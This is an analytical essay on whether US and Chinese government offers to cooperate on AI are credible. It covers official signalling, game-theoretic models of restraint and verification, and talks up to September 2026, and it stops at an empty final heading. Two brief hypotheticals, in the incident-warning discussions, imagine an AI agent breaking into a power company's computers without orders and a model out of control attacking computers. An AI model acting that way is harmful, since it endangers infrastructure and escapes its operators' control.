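# Whether rival governments can believe each other's offers to cooperate on AI

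## What a cooperation offer is and who speaks for each side

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence. Their governments compete over the technology and sometimes propose to manage its dangers together. A cooperation offer is a proposal that two rivals talk, warn each other, share methods or accept limits. It is credible if the receiver has good reason to expect the rival to honor it.

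In mid-September 2026 the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times attacked an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Its editorial writers described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Within two weeks the Chinese and American governments had agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Both could happen partly because Amodei and the two presidents proposed very different things, and partly because neither Amodei nor the newspaper could commit a government.

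### Four kinds of offer

To accept an offer of talks, a government needs to believe only that the other side will send people who know the subject, and it can walk out at any time. When American and Chinese officials held their first government-level meeting on AI, in May 2024, they issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and each side afterwards called the exchange constructive. A government with no intention of cooperating could have done all of that, so a rival learns little from attendance alone.

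Incident warnings require more trust. The receiver has to believe that the rival will pick up the phone even when one of the rival's own companies may have caused the incident, and that the message will be true. If an AI agent built in one country broke into a power company's computers in the other without anyone ordering it to, a prompt call could prevent retaliation, but only if the people who took the call did not dismiss it as a cover story. American and Chinese economic officials discussed early warnings in New York shortly before the September summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The record of older hotlines is poor. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, noted that nobody used the presidential hotline when a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance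 aircraft collided near Hainan, and that China twice closed the later military line in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

When rival governments share methods for testing AI models, both sides take a risk. In May 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on "best practices" that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The government receiving such methods has to believe that its rival uses them on its own best models and reports the results honestly. For the government giving them, the risk is revealing dangerous knowledge. A good test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon depends on knowing which steps are hard, so sharing the test reveals some of that knowledge. President Trump seemed to have a broader version of this worry when he told reporters after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open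 it up to each other," as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

Mutual limits on development require by far the most trust. Each government has to believe that the other will hold back for years, largely out of sight, even though cheating might bring a decisive lead. A government that misjudges such a limit may fall behind for good, whereas misjudging a meeting wastes only a little time. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, is therefore hard to do without. Amodei told an interviewer that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. The September agreement covers only talks and incident warnings.

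The order is rough. A narrow exchange on testing may need less trust than a hotline that has to work in a crisis, and some help is worth giving even to a rival who gives nothing back, because it makes the giver safer. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace complains that the American debate is stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think dialogue is useless unless China is desperate. A model that makes terrorists more capable is a danger whether a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou built it, and Singer thinks the United States and China can cooperate on such dangers without trust or consensus.

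### The terms of the dispute

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Training such a model takes computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute matters to diplomats because it depends on physical chips, which governments can count and stop at a border. The export controls in this dispute are the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to these goods the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States.

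A trained model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, and whoever has the list can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights a company has published for anyone to download. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's emphasis on cheap, near-frontier open-weight models largely to the constraints of export controls. Nobody can recall weights after publication, which complicates any later agreement about who may have which models.

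In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need the stronger model's weights. American officials accuse the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying American technology this way. Beijing replies that the practice is common in the industry and accuses Washington of a double standard, as La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reported.

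### Who speaks for China

Foreign analysts rank Chinese official sources by authority because the Party does. In Godwin and Miller's scheme, the general secretary of the Party outranks members of the Politburo, who outrank ministers, who outrank provincial chiefs. A statement in the name of the government outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, which outranks a remark by the ministry's spokesman. China's warnings before it attacked Vietnam in February 1979 fit this scheme. Complaints about border clashes began with local officials in July 1978, rose to "strong protests" from the Foreign Ministry that autumn, and ended in a government statement on the day of the attack. Godwin and Miller designed the ranking to detect threats of war, and its use for offers is narrower. Analysts can use it to judge how much of the leadership backs an offer, but not whether the leadership will keep it.

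The table extends their ranking to the other voices that comment on AI. Its lower half is looser than its upper half.

| Voice | Whose view it carries | Weight as a guide to government policy |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and other leaders, including official readouts of their meetings | Party and state leadership | Full, by rank of the leader |
| Government statements, ministry statements, ministry spokesmen | The state | Full, in that order |
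| People's Daily editorials and "commentator" articles | The Party's Central Committee | Full, editorials first |
| Zhong Sheng articles in People's Daily | The newspaper, on foreign affairs | A deliberate message, below an editorial |
| Qiushi, the Party's journal of theory | Whoever signs the article | High if Xi signs, otherwise modest |
| Xinhua, the state news agency | The State Council (the cabinet) | High for the official account of events, low for ordinary commentary |
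| China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper | Its editors, or the signed author | Low for signed opinion |
| Global Times | A commercial newspaper under People's Daily | A hint at most |
| Yuyuantantian | A social media account linked to the broadcaster CCTV | A hint, stronger if a ministry follows it |
| University institutes | Their own scholars | Advice to the government |

A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting, and the two sides' versions seldom match exactly. In September, the White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's announcement the next day used "artificial intelligence". Both accounts include the dialogue and the incident channel, which is better evidence of a shared commitment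 than anything only one side mentions.

Zhong Sheng is a pen name that sounds like a short form of "China's Voice" in Chinese. China Media Project lists it with more than a dozen other invented authors, and *Secret codes of political propaganda* describes such names as a code that tells Party members which unit is behind an article. Scholars disagree about how much weight outsiders should give these articles. Godwin and Miller do not count any signed article in People's Daily as authoritative. Gitter and Fang (2017), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, found that the pen names they studied do represent the organ above them, although with less authority than the paper's premium commentary. Whatever their exact rank, the articles can contain signals that a negotiator would want to know about. During the 2025 tariff dispute, the Zhong Sheng writers attacked American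 protectionism but also, in the Lowy Institute's reading, presented a China ready to cooperate as an equal without conceding its core interests.

Scholars also disagree about Xinhua. Godwin and Miller treat its commentary as authoritative only when the agency marks it as "authorized". In *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Clyde Yicheng Wang, a political scientist who interviewed staff at Chinese official outlets, places Xinhua and CCTV News at the top beside People's Daily. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Godwin and Miller were looking for warnings in a crisis and Wang was describing the media system as a whole.

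Global Times is the hardest Chinese state outlet for foreign readers to interpret. It has to earn its own money and uses strong language to do so. In 2021 its editor, Hu Xijin, wrote that Chinese missiles would probably hit Australian soil if Australian troops came to fight in the Taiwan Strait. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, in RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021), judged that this was not a government threat, because no ministry had repeated it, other state media had not amplified it, and Hu had written in English for a foreign audience. On this view, the newspaper shows the outer limits of what one may say in China. According to Wang, however, People's Daily can instruct Global Times to write on a given topic, and the propaganda system uses the newspaper for signals that it wants to keep vague. A harsh editorial therefore may or may not carry an official message, and the propaganda system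 benefits from that uncertainty.

A sensible check is to see what higher-ranking people say. On the day of the "Cold War" editorial, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave a milder answer. He called for open and inclusive AI development and warned that fearmongering and confrontation would harm AI governance, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. He was also critical, but his words left far more room for a deal.

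Yuyuantantian, also written Yuyuan Tantian, can change its tone quickly. On 30 August 2026 it asked how Anthropic had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony" (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026). On 27 September it posted about China and the United States' joint responsibility for managing AI, according to The Business Times' *China media says US shares responsibility for managing AI*. Social media staff work under lighter control than print editors. One employee at an official outlet told Wang that if restrictions on the print edition stood at level 9 or 10, those on new media stood at 4 or 5. Analysts still watch the account, with good reason. In May 2025 it posted that Washington had been asking for tariff talks through several channels, and Trivium China, in *China indicates willingness to talk trade* (2025), took the post as a sign that Beijing was willing to negotiate.

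Harsh rhetoric can even help a government compromise. George Washington University's *The Art of Persuasion* summarises Frances Wang's book on border disputes, which argues that when the Chinese public is more hawkish than the government, state media run a "pacification campaign" to calm it. If that is right, harsh press coverage does not rule out a moderate policy. The argument may not apply well to AI, because few people feel as strongly about chips as they do about territory.

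Scholars at university institutes and people who write signed opinion pieces in China Daily cannot commit a government to anything. Their articles are useful as early evidence of arguments that officials may later adopt. Godwin and Miller count think tanks among the many bodies that now try to influence foreign policy.

### Who speaks for the United States

American warnings of force also escalate in steps. Godwin and Miller describe how they rise from "no option has been taken off the table" to talk of having no other choice, with speakers ranging from State Department officials to the president. The Party expects its leaders to present one position on foreign affairs, but the American system lacks that discipline, and a president may present two positions in a single interview. In May 2026, Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" on AI, but also that it was hard for competitors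 to agree on them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry formally announced a new AI dialogue before the White House had announced anything. In September, the White House published first, and Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Written White House documents are probably the better guide to what the government has accepted, and the president's remarks are probably the better guide to how much further he is willing to go.

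A department can speak only for its own powers. The Treasury Secretary can speak for the talks he leads, but not for the chip rules, which the Commerce Department administers. Congress can upset any department's assurances, even without passing a law. In 1995 the Clinton administration assured Beijing for months that it would not give Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to visit his old university. The House and Senate then passed nonbinding resolutions demanding the visa, almost unanimously, and the administration gave way. Lee's hosts called the visit private, but Beijing treated it as another step in upgrading official ties with Taiwan and responded with military exercises and missile tests over the next nine months.

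Former officials have no authority to speak for their governments, but governments still listen to them. One of the questions in RAND's guide to Chinese threats is whether Beijing has sent consistent messages through trusted intermediaries, "especially former officials". Former officials can also carry offers to cooperate, and either government can disown them if an offer goes badly.

A private company cannot make an offer on a government's behalf, because it cannot deliver what the government would have to promise. Anthropic can slow its own work, but it cannot bind its competitors, change export controls or sign an agreement with Beijing. Trump dismissed the calls to slow down two days after Amodei published his essay, while some members of Congress were asking for new rules.

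A reader in Beijing may still have reason to see such an essay as close to official. American AI companies present themselves as partners in a national effort, and Chhabra told the senators that they have a responsibility to put their country's security first. They also helped persuade Washington that it was in a race with China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The government can also give them orders. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check who was foreign, so it withdrew the models everywhere. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a signed article in China Daily, cited the episode as proof that Washington was tightening its control over the technology. Three months after the order, the heads of American technology companies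 were guests at Xi's state banquet, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

Besides a slowdown, Amodei's essay urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Trump refused the slowdown, but restricting chip sales was already American policy, so the part of the proposal that had a government's support would hurt China.

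## What makes an offer from a rival believable

A rival may disbelieve even a president who has full authority to make an offer. Suppose he proposes that both countries stop training more powerful AI models for two years. He may be insincere and want the other side to stop while his own laboratories catch up. He may be sincere today but have a strong reason to break the freeze next year if his engineers tell him they are close to a breakthrough. Or one of his laboratories may go on training such models, with or without his knowledge, and nobody abroad would find out.

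These doubts need different remedies, so it matters which of them a government has. An inspector can establish that a data center is idle, but not what the president will want next year. The president can show that he means what he says this year by making a sacrifice, though that would not reveal what is happening inside the data center.

Trust, credibility and verification are distinct. Trust is a belief about what the other side wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats it as a probability in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains that this is the probability, in one government's view, that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Credibility belongs to a particular offer, and verification concerns what the rival does afterwards.

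An offer can be credible without trust. Banks lend to strangers because they can take the house if the borrower stops paying. It is also common to trust someone whose offer isn't credible, such as a friend who sincerely promises to repay a loan but is about to lose his job.

### Why promises alone say little

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs, though it can still inform people. Its example is a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she were able and be miserable in it if she were not, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If the job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim to be able even if she is not, and the employer learns nothing from her answer. If she would like to exaggerate a little but not a lot,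 vague statements can carry some information.

An offer of AI restraint is usually weak evidence that a government will keep its word. A government that means to race ahead also wants its rival to hold back, so it too will say that it favors restraint. Some incident warnings are easier to believe. If a model is out of control and attacking computers in both countries, a government that knows how to stop it gains by telling the other, so even a hostile rival's message would be worth reading. A claim that the incident was an accident is harder to believe, since a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same.

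Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why states fight. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both prefer to it. One reason they miss it is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to misstate them. In his bargaining model, one state announces what it would fight for, and the other then decides how much to demand. If the first state loses nothing by announcing one thing rather than another, the second makes the same demand whatever it hears, because if some announcement led to a smaller demand, every state would make it.

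Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. In the same crisis the German chancellor pretended to go along with a British proposal for a mediation conference, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this pretense may be one reason Britain did not warn Germany more strongly sooner.

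Revealing the truth can also hurt an honest government. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at about even. Japan could not change the Russians' minds by saying that its army was good, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A government that wants to prove what its AI laboratories are doing has a similar problem, because the best evidence is often the material it most wants to keep secret.

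Even so, a government need not ignore everything a rival says. Farrell and Rabin concede that ignoring all cheap talk is always logically consistent, but they call it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. In practice, they say, people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### Why a sincere promise may not last

Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side lies. Suppose two gunslingers live in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than have an open gunfight. They understand each other perfectly, but neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, because each would gain by breaking the promise. Meeting every day does not solve the problem, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot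 punish the other for breaking it.

Shifts in power create a slower version of the same problem. Before 1914 Russia was growing stronger, and Austria and Germany feared how it would use that strength in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there to avoid an early attack. But once it was stronger, Russia could have made Austria give way without a war, and it would have been tempted to do so whatever its leaders had once intended. Fearon judges that such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Concessions that shift power can cause the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. An AI pause that let the weaker side catch up would raise this worry for the leader, who would face a stronger rival when the pause ended.

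A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for artificial superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular increase the risk that one state attacks before another develops it.

Governments can also change their minds. Jervis (1978) wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". This problem is harder to solve with inspections than the gunslingers', whose motives never change. Jervis notes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not develop aggressive intentions later, although it relieves immediate worries and gives some warning.

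Offers are harder to believe when cheating can be hidden. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, highlights whether states can tell cooperation from defection. If they can't, an insincere government can make false promises without being caught, and a sincere one gets no credit for keeping its word. How much of a rival's AI development outsiders could see is a technical question, but the effect of that visibility on the decision to cooperate is easy to calculate.

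### A game of restraint

In this example, two governments each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are one government's payoffs. They are invented, and only their order and the rough size of the gaps between them matter.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

A government with these payoffs does best if both sides show restraint and worst if it restrains itself alone. If both governments have them, game theorists call the situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Governments do not always notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis cites a 1903 memorandum in which the British army considered a railway race with Russia near the Persian border. The army compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built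 alone and if both built, and concluded in favor of building without mentioning that neither might build.

Now suppose the rival is trustworthy with probability *p*, and that it will show restraint if it is trustworthy and race if it isn't. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. So a government that thinks its rival is probably trustworthy, say with 60 percent confidence, should still race, even though it likes mutual restraint best.

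Verification changes this sum without changing anybody's character. Suppose the government catches a cheating rival with probability *d*, early enough to start racing itself and get 2 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*), and the threshold becomes

*p* ≥ (2 − 2*d*) / (3 − 2*d*).

If the checks catch half of all cheating in time, the required belief falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If they catch 90 percent, it falls to 1/6. A government could then reasonably restrain itself toward a rival it thinks will probably cheat, because cheating would do little harm.

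The words "in time" are essential, because a satellite photograph that reveals a secret data center after its owner has finished training the model adds nothing to *d*.

### How an offer changes a belief

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its rival is trustworthy. With no way to check on the rival, it needs that probability to be 0.67 before it cooperates. How much an offer from the rival should change the probability depends on how often trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals would each make such an offer.

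A speech in favor of restraint is a first example of an offer that requires little sacrifice. Suppose 30 of 100 rivals are trustworthy, and that 90 percent of trustworthy rivals and 80 percent of untrustworthy ones would make the speech. Then 27 trustworthy rivals and 56 untrustworthy ones make it. Since 27 of the 83 speeches come from trustworthy rivals, hearing one raises the belief that a rival is trustworthy only from 0.30 to about 0.33.

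A costly signal is an act that a government planning to cheat would lose too much by imitating. Suppose a government's belief that its rival is trustworthy starts at 0.3, and that 60 percent of trustworthy rivals would take such a step but only 10 percent of untrustworthy ones would. Out of 100 rivals, 18 trustworthy and 7 untrustworthy ones would act, so seeing the act raises belief to 18/25, or 0.72. That is enough for restraint even without checks. To raise belief from 0.3 to the threshold, trustworthy rivals must be at least 4.7 times as likely to take the step as untrustworthy ones, and here they are six times as likely. If the rival does nothing, belief should fall to 0.16, even though 40 percent of trustworthy rivals also do nothing.

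An offer is more believable if making it is a greater sacrifice for an untrustworthy government than for a trustworthy one. In Kydd's theory, both kinds of government suffer when someone exploits their restraint, but the untrustworthy kind also gives up a chance it wanted to exploit the other side. Spending a fortune on a summit, by contrast, mainly shows that a government has the money. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that reassurance works if trustworthy governments will accept more risk than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation.

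The practical recommendation is therefore to begin with a smaller deal of the right size. In an example based on the payoffs above, an untrustworthy government gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint, its other payoffs are unchanged, and both sides start with a belief of 0.3. Before the main agreement, they hold a trial whose stakes are some fraction of the main ones.

The trial's stakes are a fraction of those in the main agreement. A trustworthy government loses 1.1 times that fraction, on average, by restraining itself in the trial when it could have raced. But it has a 0.3 chance of meeting another trustworthy government and getting 4 instead of 2 in the main agreement, an expected gain of 0.6. It will therefore take part if the fraction is below about 0.55. An untrustworthy government can also gain 0.6, by winning the other's confidence and then betraying it, but it loses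 1.7 times the fraction by restraining itself in the trial. It will pretend to be trustworthy only if the fraction is below about 0.35. A trial with about 35 to 55 percent of the main stakes therefore separates the two kinds of government. Below that range both would restrain themselves, and above it neither would, so the trial wouldn't tell them apart.

Kydd concludes, in a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote, that security-seeking states can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The arithmetic supports this, but the range of stakes that would work can become very narrow. With a starting belief of 0.1, the trial would have to carry between about 10.5 and 11.8 percent of the main stakes, which is finer than any diplomat could measure.

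Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played a two-round game for small sums of money. They gave each player either trustworthy or untrustworthy incentives, told players how likely their partner was to be trustworthy, and varied the stakes of the opening round. As Kydd predicted, trustworthy pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the opening stakes were neither very low nor very high. A cooperative opening move also became better evidence that a player was trustworthy as the stakes rose. Fewer than 60 percent of these moves came from trustworthy players at the lowest stakes, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest.

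However, the effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. When initial trust was low, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar a round may cooperate more or less readily than heads of government would. But the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, which real leaders don't, so the theory probably overstates the chances of cooperation between governments that start out deeply suspicious. Separate experiments examine whether people also value a proposal less merely because a rival made it.

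### When the payoffs are different

According to the abstract of *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, simple games of this sort are usually inadequate models of the problem. This one, for example, gives the players only two choices, whereas diplomats can bargain over the length, scope and terms of a deal. The game is still useful for finding out which assumptions the conclusion depends on. The table gives the lowest belief at which restraint is the better choice under several different assumptions.

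| Assumption | No checks | Checks catch 90 percent of cheating in time |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Restraining alone costs far more (−10 instead of 0) | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Racing alone pays 4 and mutual restraint 3 | Restraint never pays | 0.20, if each side checks the other |

#### Racing alone pays more than mutual restraint

This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Neither trusting the rival's intentions nor checking on it more closely removes a government's own temptation to cheat. That temptation weakens if the rival can check too. When the rival is restrained, a government expects 4 − 2*d* from cheating, where *d* is the chance that the rival catches it, so it prefers to keep the deal once that chance is at least half. It may even have reason to invite inspectors, since they make its own promise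 believable.

Such an agreement can be credible even if neither side trusts the other, and keeping it may not build much trust. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that when a government promptly repays every good and bad act in kind, hostile rivals have strong incentives to behave well, so their good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. Two governments might comply through ten years of strict inspections, and each might still not know what the other would do if the inspections ended.

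#### A short lead is decisive

If a few months' lead let one country dominate the other for good, holding back while the rival did not would be a catastrophe. Setting the payoff for that outcome at −10 raises the required belief to 0.92 without checks, so the costly signal in the example, which raised belief to 0.72, would no longer be enough. It would be enough with checks that catch 90 percent of cheating in time, because they lower the required belief to 0.55. A decisive lead therefore makes it much more likely that governments need both signals and checks. It also leaves them less time to detect cheating.

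A decisive lead may also raise the reward for racing alone, which would put the governments in the gunslingers' position. In Fearon's analysis of military attack, no peaceful settlement can enforce itself if going first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting (measured on the same scale). But he doubts that this extreme case has often caused wars. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages shrink the range of workable deals and so make other problems harder to solve.

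Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first. The two camps could have agreed completely about Soviet intentions and still recommended opposite policies. Much of the disagreement about AI restraint is probably also about how dangerous a rival's lead would be.

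Uncertainty about the value of a lead can by itself undermine cooperation. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if both preferred it, because they could talk. He noted that Thomas Schelling had suggested that each side's fear of the other's fear could drive both to attack, while Robert Powell had argued that rational adversaries would not be caught in such a spiral. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) gives Schelling's worry new support. In its model, each government has a good but slightly inaccurate estimate of whether racing alone would benefit it.

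A government whose estimate shows that racing clearly pays will race. A government whose estimate is just barely reassuring must assume about an even chance that its rival has a worse estimate and will race. In the original game, restraint requires a 2/3 chance that the rival will also hold back, so this government races too. A government with a slightly more reassuring estimate must then worry that its rival is in that position, and the reasoning continues upward until nobody restrains. Two governments can both be certain that restraint would be best for both and still race. Talking beforehand often does not help. No cabinet reasons through dozens of such steps, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions. Checks can also prevent the chain from starting, because if they catch more than half of all cheating in time, the required belief drops below 1/2 and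 even odds are enough for restraint.

#### Nobody knows the next government

Suppose a rival government is certainly trustworthy today, but each year it has a 10 percent chance of being replaced by one that would break the deal. After four years, the chance that a trustworthy government is still in charge is 0.66, just below the original threshold. Complete trust in the present leaders is therefore not enough for a five-year promise without checks. The government making the decision also cannot guarantee that its own successor will keep the deal. Its rival knows this and will take precautions, which will look like preparations to cheat.

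A partial remedy, which Jervis takes from Schelling, is to break one large transaction into many small ones. Each side then sees whether the other has kept its part before risking more, and one betrayal does little harm compared with the value of continued cooperation. This suits a deal to share test methods better than a freeze, where a single breach might be decisive. Small steps are also hard to reconcile with the trial described above, which has to be large enough to tempt a cheat.

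### States are not single actors

All these models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences. In reality, a deal on AI depends on leaders, ministries, legislatures and the companies that own the computers. A president may be sincere while an agency ignores him. Suppose the leader will keep a deal with probability 0.9, the legislature will not interfere with probability 0.9, and the companies will obey with probability 0.8. If these are independent, the deal survives with probability of about 0.65, which is again too low, even though each of the three looks reliable separately.

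Fearon agrees that domestic politics and irrational leaders matter, but replies that nobody can say how much without first knowing what rational, unified states would do. If even such states can fail to make a deal, replacing a bad leader or correcting a misunderstanding may not be enough to secure one. Kydd's textbook, *International Relations Theory*, defends the assumption of rationality in a similar way, calling it "clearly false" as a description but perhaps close enough in some contexts. For AI offers, Fearon's reply defends the three doubts well, but it is a weaker defense of any single number for *p*. An analyst should identify who could break the promise and make a separate estimate for each.

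Internal divisions can also make a promise more believable. Fearon says a leader can back an announcement by risking political damage at home if it proves false, and he admits that this departs from the model of a state as a single actor. A perfectly secure leader faces no such risk, so he has to put his international reputation at risk, spend money or accept military danger instead. By this reasoning, Xi Jinping, who faces no election, would have to rely more on visible and expensive acts than an American president would, although the next election puts an American president's promise at greater risk.

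## What Washington and Beijing have offered each other on AI

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The American readout tied the talks to AI safety and the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese readout just listed an AI dialogue among the areas of cooperation. Neither leader gave anything up, but the agreement led to a meeting six months later. Chinese diplomats were still citing what the leaders had settled in San Francisco at that point, according to Geopolitechs.

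### Geneva and Lima, 2024

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the National Security Council, which advises the president, and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with technology regulators in supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that the Americans had come to manage particular risks, while the Chinese saw the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like their earlier talks on climate.

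The two sides also disagreed about who should write the rules. According to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report of the Chinese readout, China offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards for AI. China wants the United Nations at the center of that framework, but the Americans did not endorse this.

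The governments later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place. The second round was delayed partly because the delegations had set themselves no joint task in Geneva that required another meeting, and partly because China's main complaint was about chip controls that the Americans were not offering to relax. Donald Trump's administration then showed little interest in AI safety talks with China. Geopolitechs observes that negotiations about AI came to focus on chips and computing power instead.

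At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi also agreed that humans must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. They called for prudence in developing military AI as well. China's official summary of the meeting repeated the position, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, so both governments had put it in writing.

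Washington and Beijing can each expect the other to keep to the Lima statement out of self-interest, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war on its own. For the same reason, the statement is little evidence of whether either government would keep a promise that hurt its interests. It also doesn't limit how far a human may rely on the machine, so someone with five minutes to approve a launch that an AI system recommends would still formally be in control.

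### The Beijing summit, May 2026

A new American model, Anthropic's Mythos, helped to revive the subject. Anthropic had withheld it from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called it a "step function jump" in power. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Bessent announced on television that the "two AI superpowers" were going to start talking.

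Bessent promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but he also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in the technology. He then said the administration would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and roll them out to the world, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that Washington was inviting them, as the weaker party, to adopt American rules.

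The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. Two days after its publication, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

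Events in September proved that the dialogue was real, so the leaders had agreed on something despite the omission. The White House may have preferred to publicize sales rather than talks with a competitor about restraint. Relations over AI were also poor at the time. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and the Chinese government had blocked the American company Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool.

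Four months then passed without a meeting. In July, Reuters learned that Bessent would lead talks in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the talks to produce little more than basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The documents the two governments published in September do not define the term.

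### New York, 20 September

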